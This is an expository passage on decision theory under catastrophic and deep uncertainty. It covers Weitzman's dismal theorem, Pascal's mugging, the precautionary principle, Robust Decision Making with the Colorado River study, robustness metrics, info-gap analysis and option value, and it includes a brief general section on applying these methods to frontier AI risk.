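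The expected loss depends on whether probabilities fall faster than losses rise. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing 10, a 1% chance of losing 100, a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000, and so on. Each disaster adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If the probability fell a hundredfold at each step instead of tenfold, the disasters would add 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the total would never exceed about 1.11. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly.

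### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when people have little experience of extremes. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, began with a standard assumption about risk aversion. If C is future consumption, with today's level set at 1, its value to society is

U(C) = C^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

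where η measures how strongly people dislike risk. A common choice is η = 2, which makes the value −1/C. Halving consumption from 1 to 0.5 then costs 1 unit of value, while halving it from 0.01 to 0.005 costs 100. As consumption approaches zero, the loss grows without limit.

Next, let Y be the logarithm of future consumption, and suppose it follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with average μ and standard deviation s. If economists know s, the expected value of 1/C is

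exp(−μ + s²/2)

which is finite. Economists have used formulas of this kind in thousands of papers.

In practice, economists have to estimate s from limited data, so they must average over all the values it might have, including large ones. This produces a curve called Student's t, which looks much like the bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails. The chance of an outcome more than five standard deviations below average is about 1 in 3.5 million if an economist knows s, but about 1 in 3,700 if she has estimated it from ten observations.

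Far out in the tail, the likelihood of an outcome falls only as a power of its distance from the average, while 1/C rises exponentially. With ten observations, moving from Y = −10 to Y = −100 makes an outcome about 10¹¹ times less likely but makes 1/C about 10³⁹ times larger. The expected loss is therefore infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but any finite number leaves the expected loss infinite. (Weitzman's own proof uses the value of one extra unit of consumption, which behaves in the same way.)

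At Y = −100, consumption would be about 10⁻⁴⁴ of today's level, which is meaningless because everyone would have died long before it fell that far. Weitzman therefore set a minimum level of consumption, representing the end of civilisation. He tied this minimum to λ, which measures how much consumption society would give up to reduce the chance of its own destruction. For an individual's risk of death, studies suggest that λ is about 100, so a typical person would give up about 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. For a whole civilisation, λ is presumably much higher, but nobody knows how much.

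When η = 2, the minimum is 1/(1 + λ). The table shows the share of consumption that society would give up to avoid a 0.5% chance of destruction. Weitzman calculated the middle row, and the others follow from the same formula.

| λ | Minimum consumption | Share society would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1% of today's | 33% |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | about 0.01% | 98% |

According to the dismal theorem, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ does, however much data economists have. In practice, a cost-benefit analysis can therefore depend mainly on the value of λ, which nobody knows how to choose.

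Weitzman thought climate change was a case of this kind. From 22 published studies, he estimated a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C. After including the greenhouse gases that warming itself would release, for example from thawing permafrost, he estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain", and they now look too high. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that a doubling would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming, though this range excludes some of the slower feedbacks that Weitzman included.

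### What the theorem depends on

Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that zero consumption is infinitely bad. If that were true, the world would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of it hitting the Earth were 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Societies do not behave like this, and it is hard to see why they should.

The expected loss is infinite only if the tail is also fat enough for the degree of risk aversion, η. In a simplified version, Nordhaus supposed that the likelihood of very low consumption, C, falls in proportion to Cᵏ as C approaches zero. The expected loss is then finite whenever η is less than k + 2. It is finite with k = 1.5 and η = 2.5, but infinite with k = 1 and η = 3.5. Weitzman's version produces an infinite loss more easily because he put the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, where even a modest tail implies extremely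 large falls in consumption itself.

Nordhaus looked for evidence in the economic history of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by more than half over a decade in about 1.1% of cases, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. He concluded that the tail was too thin for the theorem unless η was at least 4, which he considered higher than people's behaviour normally suggests. This is the weakest part of his reply. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, report that economists commonly use values from 2 to 5. The most extreme observations also all came from Liberia, which could still trade with other countries and receive aid from them, whereas a global collapse would leave no outside country to help.

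He also used Antarctic ice cores to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C of warming. Even if that limit holds, economists would still not know how much damage 12°C would do. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), a reply to an earlier version of the objections, Weitzman complained about extrapolating damage at high temperatures from guesses about damage at low ones. Two of the formulas he discussed can be set to give the same 2% loss of consumption at 2.5°C, but at 20°C one gives a loss of 57% and the other 73%. There are no data to show which is right.

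Nordhaus's best point is that the theorem leaves out policies. It describes how bad the future might be, but a government needs to know how much an action would improve it. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their place in the tail wouldn't matter to the decision, just as the loss of a million didn't matter when partial limits saved only 30 of it.

Weitzman accepted that nobody would pay an infinite amount. Economists can get a finite answer by capping the losses, cutting off the tail or assuming a different kind of risk aversion, but he argued that the answer would still be large and would depend on exactly how they did this. The table above supports his argument. He still wanted economists to do cost-benefit analysis, as long as they tried many assumptions about extremes and told politicians when the answer depended on those assumptions.

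Baldwin thinks the focus on 10°C or 20°C of warming may be a distraction. Economic models have typically put the damage from 4–5°C at 1% to 5% of output, which some leading experts consider far too low. If experts disagree that much about a fairly likely outcome, a government can face very different estimates without considering a very unlikely one. Before arguing about extreme warming, an official should therefore check how much of the disagreement would remain without it.

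### Pascal's mugging

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates the problem without statistics. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with something far more valuable. Pascal doesn't believe him. But if Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the mugger is honest, the mugger can promise him something worth 10 trillion wallets. The offer is then worth 10 wallets on average, so a Pascal who maximises expected value has to hand over his wallet. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for this willingness to give up something certain for a tiny chance of something vast.

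Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less believable. If the chance that the mugger is honest falls faster than the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. This reply is sensible, but it assumes that the chance keeps falling fast enough however large the promise becomes. Pascal has no more evidence for that than Weitzman's economists had about the far tail of their probability distribution.

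Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, showed that the difficulty extends beyond expected value. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, which seems a good trade. He keeps offering swaps, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability of about 2 in 10²², and will almost certainly die at once.

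Any theory of how to value such tickets has to accept one of three unattractive conclusions:

- A reckless theory approves of every trade, and so of giving up a certain year for almost no chance of anything.
- A timid theory rejects some trade, even though it would make the prize enormously larger for a tiny increase in risk.
- A non-transitive theory holds that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first.

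The third conclusion is hard to act on. Someone who prefers each new ticket to the old one, but also prefers the first to the last, might pay a small fee for every trade and then another to get the first one back. The choice is therefore usually between recklessness and timidity.

### Capping losses or ignoring small chances

One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how bad any outcome can be. Suppose an official scores losses on a scale that stops at 1,000, and gives 990 to a disaster that kills a billion people. A disaster that kills all eight billion can then score at most 10 points more. Reducing certain extinction to a billion deaths would save seven billion lives but lower the score by at most 10 points. Cutting the chance of a billion-death disaster by 1.1 percentage points would save 11 million lives on average but lower the expected score by 10.89 points, so she would choose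 that instead. With a higher limit, this problem would arise only with larger disasters, but the extreme scenario would again have more influence.

Another way is to treat probabilities below some very small threshold as zero. This solves the mugger problem, but the threshold is arbitrary, and whether a risk falls below it depends on how people divide up their activities. A regulator who approved AI systems one at a time, as in Vredenburgh's example, could ignore the small risk from each, however large the total became. Applying the threshold to the whole series would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which systems belonged in the series. Weitzman had a related complaint about economists who set small, imprecise probabilities to exactly zero.

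The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes a more relaxed view. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), he argues that people may set decision theory aside when it leads to paradox, since they managed without it for most of history. That seems right for the mugger, whom anyone can safely ignore. The advice is less helpful to an official deciding what to do about a 0.1% risk, because she needs to know whether decision theory still works in her case.

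In most disputes about catastrophe, the probabilities are much higher than those in the paradox. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. People buy insurance against risks of that size, and doing so isn't considered fanatical. But a single policy may change the probability by much less. A research grant that cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives on average among people now alive, and far more if the calculation included future generations. The grant's value would then depend on a probability that nobody could measure, and the worry about fanaticism would return.

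### Making the precautionary principle usable

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This principle does not specify which measures to take. Some campaigners prefer a stronger principle that requires precautions against any serious threat. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein objected that such a principle forbids everything, since precautions and inaction can both cause serious harm.

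Stephen Gardiner avoided this by limiting when the principle applies. His conditions for using maximin exclude the mugger, whose threat or promise is not realistic, but he thought climate change might well meet them. The hardest condition to satisfy is that people care little about gains above the level that the cautious option guarantees. Someone in a rich country might accept that the extra growth from burning coal matters little, but someone in a poor country that needs cheap electricity for its hospitals could reasonably disagree.

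Climate economists have defended policies that match two of Sunstein's versions of the precautionary principle for catastrophic harm, keeping a margin of safety and trying to eliminate the worst case. Farber quotes Nordhaus comparing each year's emissions to a spin of a roulette wheel and recommending an insurance premium against the worst results, though Nordhaus admitted it was hard to say how large the premium should be. Two other economists wanted a carbon price high enough to keep warming well away from 6°C. Nordhaus and Weitzman therefore disagreed less about whether to insure than their argument over infinity suggests, and the harder question was how much to spend on insurance.

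Daniel Steel gave a more general answer to Sunstein's objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). On his account, a version of the principle has to state how serious a harm must be, and how much evidence for it is needed, to justify a precaution. The precaution must then pass the same test as the activity it would replace. If several pass, the government should choose one that costs less.

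Take Japan's reactors, and suppose the rule forbids any policy that could realistically kill 1,000 people. It then forbids running the reactors, but it also forbids closing them the way Japan did, because higher electricity prices alone may have killed more than 4,500. If the rule forbids only policies that could kill 100,000 people, and an accident that bad is a realistic possibility, it allows the closure but not running the reactors. It might also allow closing them while subsidising old people's heating, with fewer deaths. The test doesn't show which threshold is right, but it rules out holding the reactors to a stricter standard than the closure.

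### When every option risks catastrophe

A rule against any realistic chance of global catastrophe sometimes excludes every option. Weitzman asked how governments should weigh the fat tail of climate change against the fat tails of possible remedies, including nuclear power and geoengineering. One form of geoengineering would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. If a war stopped the spraying after several decades, much of the warming it had masked could return within a few years. The rule might therefore forbid both spraying and not spraying.

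Enormous stakes were a powerful argument when only one option was dangerous, but they favor neither option when both could end in catastrophes that are about equally bad. Let V be the loss from either catastrophe, p the chance of catastrophe without spraying and r the chance with it. When V is far larger than all other losses, the government should spray if r is less than p, however large V is. If losses have no limit, both options have an infinite expected loss, so expected loss cannot rank them even if one is twice as likely to end in catastrophe.

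The government has to compare two poorly known probabilities instead. Suppose p is between 1% and 10%, and r is between 2% and 5%. Maximin can't decide between the options because their worst outcomes are equally bad. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule compares the upper ends of the ranges and favours spraying. If critics persuaded the government that r could be as high as 12%, the same rule would favour not spraying. People usually know less about a new technology than about an old danger, so the technology's range will often be wider and the rule will tend to count against it. This caution may be reasonable today, but it also makes research more valuable, because a narrower range could reverse the choice.

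The government can also look for a third option that avoids both dangers, such as cutting emissions faster. If two options seem equally dangerous, it has some reason to prefer the one it could more easily stop.

### Several catastrophes at once

Weitzman listed about half a dozen other threats that might be comparable to climate change, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems. A society that gave up 83% of its consumption to avoid one of them could not do the same for another. Martin and Pindyck showed that the same problem arises at much lower costs, and that a government can make the wrong choice if it judges each catastrophe separately.

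In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption at that date, so together they would reduce it to a quarter. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption today and 35% at the future date. With η = 2 and equal weight on the two periods, welfare is −(1/C today + 1/C later), so values closer to zero are better.

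| Policy | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society would pay up to 40% of its consumption to prevent either catastrophe alone, and preventing each costs 35%. It is better to prevent just one, even though an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of each would recommend preventing both. Paying for the first makes society poorer, so giving up another 35% hurts more. Society would pay 60% to prevent both, so once it has agreed to pay 40% for the first, preventing the second is worth only a third of what remains, which is less than the 35% it costs.

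Dealing with the most serious threat first can also be a mistake. In another example, preventing the worst of three catastrophes costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption. Preventing each of the other two costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the worst. Preventing all three would be better than preventing only the worst, but the best policy is to prevent the two smaller ones and leave the worst.

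Martin and Pindyck then tried rough figures for seven threats: a deadly virus, a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Preventing any one of them was worth more than it cost, but with η = 2, society should prevent only five, leaving out the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With η = 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. A higher η means greater risk aversion, which favours preventing the climate catastrophe because it is rare but very damaging.

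These results are a poor guide to which threats to ignore, since several inputs are little more than guesses. For example, the paper gives a climate catastrophe the same 0.4% chance every year, while acknowledging that the chance is more likely to rise. It also has to assume that no catastrophe has too fat a tail for the chosen level of risk aversion, because otherwise the expected losses would be infinite, as in the dismal theorem.

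The general warning is sounder, but it applies mainly when the total cost is large. A government can judge one flood barrier by itself because paying for it hardly changes how rich the country is, but paying for a long list of small projects does. If each threat costs 1.5% of consumption to prevent and preventing it is worth 2%, then with η = 2 society should stop after preventing about 17, however many remain.

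## Testing the options against many possible futures

Only q was uncertain in the government's table of three scenarios. A real government would also have to guess most of the losses, and it would leave out some awkward cases, such as a severe hazard with limits that nobody enforces, or a mild hazard with limits that cost three times as much as expected. No decision rule can correct for these guesses and omissions, because a rule only compares the figures in the table.

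Researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) around the turn of the century to find robust options, meaning options that do acceptably well across a wide range of scenarios, though they may be best in none. The procedure tests options in hundreds or thousands of futures instead of three.

### Predicting first or testing first

RDM grew partly out of an argument at RAND about computer models of war. In April 1982 Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands, and a British task force set sail to retake them. Everyone knew which forces were involved, and there was time to run the models before the fighting began, so sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers refused, saying their models provided insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the predictions. RDM's developers later answered that planners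 who cannot predict a war can still run a model many times with different assumptions to learn which assumptions their plan depends on.

Helgeson describes a similar contrast in planning for climate change. Planners who predict first ask scientists for a detailed forecast of the regional climate, then design policies to suit it. Such forecasts are slow and expensive, and scientists may focus on variables that turn out not to matter to the decision. If the forecast is overconfident, the planners will consider too narrow a set of policies. Planners who test first start with a policy and a standard it must meet, then work out which conditions would make it fall short.

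In the study of Boston's reservoirs, the analysts found these conditions by varying temperature and rainfall together. Warming increases evaporation, but enough extra rain makes up for it, so a line on a graph separates the climates in which the existing reservoirs are adequate from those in which they are not. Scientists have only one probability to estimate, the chance that the climate ends up on the dry side of the line. But if the city built another reservoir, the analysts would have to draw a new line.

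### The procedure step by step

The people involved in the decision first agree on the goals, the levers (the actions available to them), the uncertainties, and a computer model that connects them. They don't have to agree on any probabilities. They give each uncertain quantity a range wide enough to include everyone's view, so a minister who expects a disaster and a minister who doesn't can both find the future they expect among those tested.

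In this method, a future is one complete set of values for the uncertain quantities. There are usually too many futures to test them all. Ten quantities with five possible values each give almost ten million combinations, for example, so analysts pick a varied sample. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical assessment of RDM, describes an early study of climate policy in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert used a search algorithm to choose 1,611 futures. Traditional scenario planners, who write out each future as a story, often use only two or three.

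The computer then runs every option through every future and records how well each option meets the goals. Next, the analysts look for what the failures have in common, a step RAND's researchers call scenario discovery. For this, analysts often use an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM).

Suppose a city wants to test its water plan. Rainfall could change by −20% to +20%, and demand for water could grow by 0% to 40%. Analysts run the plan through 1,000 futures spread evenly over these ranges, and it fails in 195 of them. In this invented case, the plan fails whenever the growth in demand plus the loss of rainfall exceeds 35 percentage points. In a real study, nobody could read such a simple rule off the model. PRIM starts with a box that contains all 1,000 futures. It cuts a thin slice off one side of the box, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share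 of failures among the remaining futures. It repeats this until few futures are left. The table uses much thicker slices to keep the example short.

| Futures in the box | Number | Failures | Share of the box that fails | Share of all failures in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| Rainfall falls | 500 | 188 | 38% | 96% |
| Rainfall falls, and demand grows by more than 20% | 250 | 180 | 72% | 92% |
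| Rainfall falls by more than 10%, and demand grows by more than 20% | 125 | 117 | 94% | 60% |

A box's density is the share of futures inside it in which the plan fails, and its coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside it. The smallest box contains almost only failures, but it misses 40% of all failures. Many analysts would prefer the box with falling rainfall and demand growth above 20%, because it contains most of the failures and they could describe it to a mayor in one sentence. No box can contain every failure and nothing else, because the sides of a box run parallel to the axes while the true boundary runs diagonally.

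The city can now redesign its plan for those conditions. Suppose a water recycling plant would raise the limit from 35 points to 45. The number of failures would drop from 195 to about 70, and another search would show that demand grows by more than 25% in all the remaining failures. The city might then add a programme to keep demand growth below 25% and test the plan a third time. Analysts also search for new futures that would defeat the improved plan, since the original 1,000 may not include all of them.

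This approach uses probabilities only near the end, if at all. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus subsidies for low-emission technology, measuring each policy's regret in each future. As Mogensen and Thorstad recount, Robalino and Lempert then mapped which policy was better at different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from textbook assumptions, for example because technologies become cheaper as more people adopt them. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or high. Officials could use the map without settling on exact probabilities, just as the two ministers only had to decide whether the probability was above or below 17.5%.

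### The Colorado River Basin study

The Colorado River supplies water and power to nearly 40 million people and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres of farmland in the American West. A 1922 agreement splits 15 million acre-feet a year equally between a group of four upstream states and a group of three downstream states, and a later treaty allots another 1.5 million to Mexico. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres, enough to cover an acre one foot deep.) In 2010 the seven states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that helps manage the river, began studying whether the river could keep meeting their needs for the next 50 years. The bureau brought in RAND and used RDM to organise the analysis.

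The analysts combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of rules for operating the reservoirs to make 23,508 futures. They took the flows from historical measurements, reconstructions of the ancient climate and climate models. A computer model of the river and 12 reservoirs simulated each future month by month from 2012 to 2060. The analysts looked mainly for failures to meet two goals. The upstream states had to let at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year flow downstream, averaged over ten years, and the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, had to stay above an elevation of 1,000 feet.

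Under existing policies, the system missed these goals in many futures. Lake Mead was in danger when the river's long-term flow averaged below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought in which it averaged less than 13 million. Both conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so the danger didn't depend on projections of the future climate. In the climate projections, which were all at least 2°F warmer, these conditions could occur even when rain and snow were slightly above the historical average. The upstream states faced a different danger, a decline in flow that appeared only in the climate projections.

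The participants then put together four packages of measures. The reliability package focused on securing the supply, and the environmental package on protecting the river. The inclusive package contained every measure in either, and the common package only the measures in both. In the simulations, a manager checked reservoir levels and recent river flows every year and added the next most cost-effective measure whenever these fell below set thresholds.

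In the futures with declining flows, the inclusive and reliability packages led to the fewest years with a critically low Lake Mead, at a cost of $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package protected the lake less well but cost between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion. The common package kept costs down and was the easiest to agree on, but it offered less protection. Follow-up work compared gradual packages of this kind with two fixed plans. Making no changes left too little water in dry futures, and adopting every measure regardless of conditions wasted money in wet ones. Adding measures as needed avoided the worst shortages and waste, though it still led to some underinvestment in the driest futures.

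The states could start without choosing a whole package. Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*, reported that saving water in cities and on farms, and desalinating groundwater, consistently improved the system. Desalinating seawater was among the measures that could help in futures requiring more investment.

None of the packages was enough in every future. Bloom estimated in 2015 that if the chance of a severe decline in flow is around 30%, the measures in the study would probably be insufficient, and the region would need larger changes, such as water markets, new pricing or new technology. This is a break-even probability like those in the government's table, but it also shows that the study considered too few options.

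*Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning*, a 2022 article on the Colorado, calls the length and severity of the river's continuing drought unexpected. In July 2022 Lake Mead fell to about 1,040 feet, only 40 feet above the level in the study's goal. This supports the study's warning about drought, but it does not show that RDM led to better decisions, because nobody knows what the states would have done without it. RDM's developers have called for more extensive evaluation of its effects. In the University of Colorado Boulder's later *Establishing a Framework for Robust Planning in the Colorado River Basin*, researchers added optimisation, so that a computer could search for good policies as well as test the ones people proposed. They hoped to help negotiations over new operating rules for the river, due by 2026.

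### Different measures of robustness

Ranking options by robustness requires reducing each option's thousands of results to one score. There are many ways to do this, including maximin and minimax regret, but RDM analysts more often count the futures in which an option meets a set standard. The table below shows these counts for the government's three scenarios, using three different limits on acceptable loss.

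| Largest acceptable loss | Carry on | Partial limits | Strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 1 | **2** | 0 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | **3** |

Each option is the most robust at one of the limits, so we learn little from an official's claim that her preferred option "succeeds in the most scenarios" unless she also says what she counts as success.

Jonathan Herman and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a real case in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015). When they planned the water supply of a fast-growing part of North Carolina, varying how they generated options, chose futures and measured robustness led to substantially different plans. They recommended setting standards for several goals at once, after careful discussion with the people who depend on the system.

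*Robustness Metrics* (2018), by Cameron McPhail and colleagues, explains why the measures give different rankings. Measures differ in whether they use an option's actual performance or its regret, whether they concentrate on the worst futures or use all of them, and whether they are based on how good the results are or how consistent they are. Two measures that differ in these respects are more likely to rank the same options differently. The paper confirms this using water supply in Adelaide, the operation of an Italian lake and flood protection on an imaginary river based on the Rhine.

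For catastrophic risks, the most important feature of a measure is how it treats the worst futures. Suppose one water plan fails in 50 of 1,000 futures and leaves the city without drinking water each time. Another fails in 100, but only by forcing people to stop watering their gardens. Counting failures favours the first plan, even though its failures are far worse. Analysts can avoid this by setting a separate standard for disasters, or by reporting how badly each option fails as well as how often.

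### Whether counting futures brings probabilities back

Mogensen and Thorstad raise a more basic difficulty. RDM is for situations where nobody has reliable probabilities, but a measure of robustness looks very much like a probability. If an analyst prefers a plan because it succeeds in 80% of futures, she seems to assume that each future is about equally likely.

The choice of futures can change the ranking of the options. The city's original plan fails in 195 of 1,000 futures, and rainfall declines in 188 of those. Suppose a rival plan, based on larger dams, fails in 250 futures, all with rising rainfall, because the dams overflow. The original plan looks more robust. But if the analysts had included twice as many futures with falling rainfall, the original plan would fail in about 26% of them all and the rival in about 17%. Changing the sample would have the same effect as judging falling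 rainfall more likely, even though nobody had stated a probability.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the concern may be answerable. One reply is that analysts can use the futures to find the conditions in which a plan fails, and consider later how likely those conditions are. In the city's case, the plan fails when demand growth and lost rainfall add up to more than 35 points, however many dry futures are in the sample. (The density and coverage of PRIM's boxes do depend on the sample, so analysts should check that the boxes stay roughly the same when the sample changes.) Analysts can also score the options under many different sets of probabilities, as Robalino and Lempert did with their map. These replies seem sufficient for scenario discovery. But they don't help an official who simply adopts the option with the highest count, so she should give her reasons for treating the futures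 as equally likely.

### Good enough or best

Counting the futures in which an option meets a standard is a form of satisficing, which means choosing something good enough instead of looking for the best. Mogensen and Thorstad call this rule robust satisficing, and point out that robustness and satisficing can be separated. An official could care about robustness and still want the best available performance.

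One objection to satisficing is that it ignores every gain beyond the standard. With a limit of 50, a loss of 0 counts the same as a loss of 40, so carrying on is rated no higher for causing no loss in the mild scenario. This matters little if the limit marks a real threshold, such as the point at which a reservoir can no longer supply a city, but much more if an official picked a round number, because a plan that narrowly missed it might be far better in every other scenario.

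Mogensen and Thorstad defend satisficing by comparing it to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable and the one with the most votes wins. An option likewise gets one vote for each future in which it is good enough. One attraction of the comparison is that a new candidate need not affect the votes for the others. Under minimax regret, adding a complete ban changed the government's choice between the other options. If "good enough" instead means keeping losses within a fixed limit, adding the ban leaves the other options' scores unchanged.

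The advantage disappears if the standard is a limit on regret, which is common in RDM. If regret may not exceed 25, partial limits pass in all three scenarios, while carrying on and strict limits each pass in two. Adding the ban raises the regret of partial limits in the extreme scenario from 25 to 35, so all three options pass in two. An official worried about such effects should use a fixed standard, then compare the options that meet it in most futures by their actual losses. Comparing losses would also restore some of the information that satisficing leaves out.

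### Searching outward from a best guess

Info-gap analysis, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, is another method of robust satisficing. The analyst begins with a best estimate and works out how wrong it could be before an option might do unacceptably badly. If û is the estimate, u the true value and L* the largest acceptable loss, the robustness of option o is

the largest h for which L(o, u) ≤ L* whenever u is within h of û

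Suppose the official's best estimate of q is 5% and she will accept an expected loss of up to 25. Carrying on has an expected loss of 4 + 100q, which reaches 25 when q is 21%, so her estimate could be 16 percentage points too low. Partial limits reach 25 when q is about 23.3%, which allows an error of 18.3 points, so they are more robust than carrying on. Strict limits have an expected loss above 25 whatever q is, so they do not qualify. If she would accept only 20, carrying on would be more robust than partial limits, because it would allow an error of 11 points and they would allow 10.

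The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap analysis for years, including in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), because it measures robustness only around the first estimate, which may be badly wrong under severe uncertainty. Suppose an unknown quantity lies between 0 and 100, with a best estimate of 20. One option fails only between 25 and 27, and another fails everywhere above 30. Info-gap analysis gives the first option a robustness of 5 and the second a robustness of 10. It therefore favours the second, although that option fails over 70% of the range and the first fails over only 2%.

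Defenders reply that the method sets no upper limit on h, so the analyst can consider errors of any size. However, she stops widening the range for an option as soon as she finds a failure, so she never learns that the option failing between 25 and 27 is safe above 27. Defenders have a better case when the estimate is fairly reliable, since failures close to it then deserve more attention. This supports using info-gap analysis for moderate uncertainty, but not when nobody trusts the estimate.

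This objection doesn't apply to the official's use of the method, because every option in her table gets steadily worse as q rises. An option that passes at 21% also passes at every lower value, and the ranking would be the same if her estimate were 2% instead of 5%. When losses both rise and fall as q increases, she should test the options across the whole range of q before relying on distance from a best guess.

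### Robust against which danger

Two analysts can use the same measure and still disagree because they vary different assumptions. In climate policy, one may worry mainly about severe damage from warming, and another about policies that don't work. Suppose a government can choose between rapid emissions cuts that rely on a new technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air, and slower cuts combined with sea walls. The losses below are invented, and the largest acceptable loss is 40.

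| Future | Rapid cuts with new technology | Slower cuts with sea walls |
|---|---|---|
| Mild damage, technology works | 25 | 10 |
| Severe damage, technology works | 35 | 55 |
| Mild damage, technology fails | 60 | 10 |
| Severe damage, technology fails | 90 | 55 |

If an analyst assumes that the technology works and varies only the damage, rapid cuts pass every test. If she assumes mild damage and varies only whether the technology works, slower cuts pass every test. When she varies both, each option passes in two of the four futures. Rapid cuts protect better against climate damage, while slower cuts protect better against the failure of the government's own plan. Drouet and colleagues found a bad worst case for very strict carbon budgets, which is a real example of this conflict.

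Analysts should include repeal, poor enforcement and technical failure among the uncertainties, because a government testing its own policy may vary only outside conditions and assume that the policy will work as designed. In this example, they might then look for a third option, such as rapid cuts using existing technology, and test it in the same four futures.

### Using the method for advanced AI

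The bureau could test thousands of futures because it already had a detailed model of the Colorado. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews how companies and regulators manage risks from the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It finds that risk models for these systems are still at an early stage compared with those in other safety-critical industries. There is little or no past data on some of the worst outcomes, including loss of control. A single AI risk may also involve a set of interacting scenarios, and it is unclear how to express them usefully in one or several measures.

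Interacting scenarios are a good reason to test plans in many futures, and RDM does not require a long record of past disasters. But it requires a model that connects actions to outcomes. If the model leaves out the ways one AI failure could lead to another, analysts will learn nothing about them even if they run it 20,000 times.

The people involved also have to agree on what counts as failure. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI companies apply their risk thresholds differently and often omit a safety margin for errors in their assessments. As the table of acceptable losses showed, changing the threshold can change which option looks most robust.

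RDM therefore seems more useful at present for narrower questions. In cybersecurity, for example, researchers have already modelled how AI could help attackers at each step of an attack. An analyst could vary those estimates, along with the speed at which defenders repair their systems, and find the combinations in which a proposed safeguard fails. Testing a plan for superintelligent AI this way would be much harder, because experts disagree about how such systems would behave and how governments would respond. Analysts could still list the assumptions each plan depends on and ask what would happen if those assumptions were wrong. But a claim that a plan succeeds in 80% of futures would mostly reflect how they had built the model.

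## Acting now or waiting to learn more

An official who has only a crude model of a danger may want to wait until researchers have a better one. She has to compare what she might learn by waiting with the harm the delay would do. She also needs to know which of her choices she could reverse later.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop land when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it in its natural state. Building now destroys the wilderness permanently, while waiting leaves society free to build later. The benefits of development therefore have to cover the value of the lost wilderness and the value of keeping the choice open, which is called option value. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis in the same year.

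Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set out the argument in its simplest form. There are two periods, and society learns the true value of the land at the start of the second. If B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in each period, leaving the land wild at first is worth

B₁(wild) + E[max(B₂(wild), B₂(built))]

because society will pick the better use once it knows which that is. An analyst who ignores the chance to learn calculates

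B₁(wild) + max(E[B₂(wild)], E[B₂(built)])

which picks the use that looks better on average today. The first figure is never smaller than the second, and the difference between them is the option value. Fisher admitted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had used the second formula.

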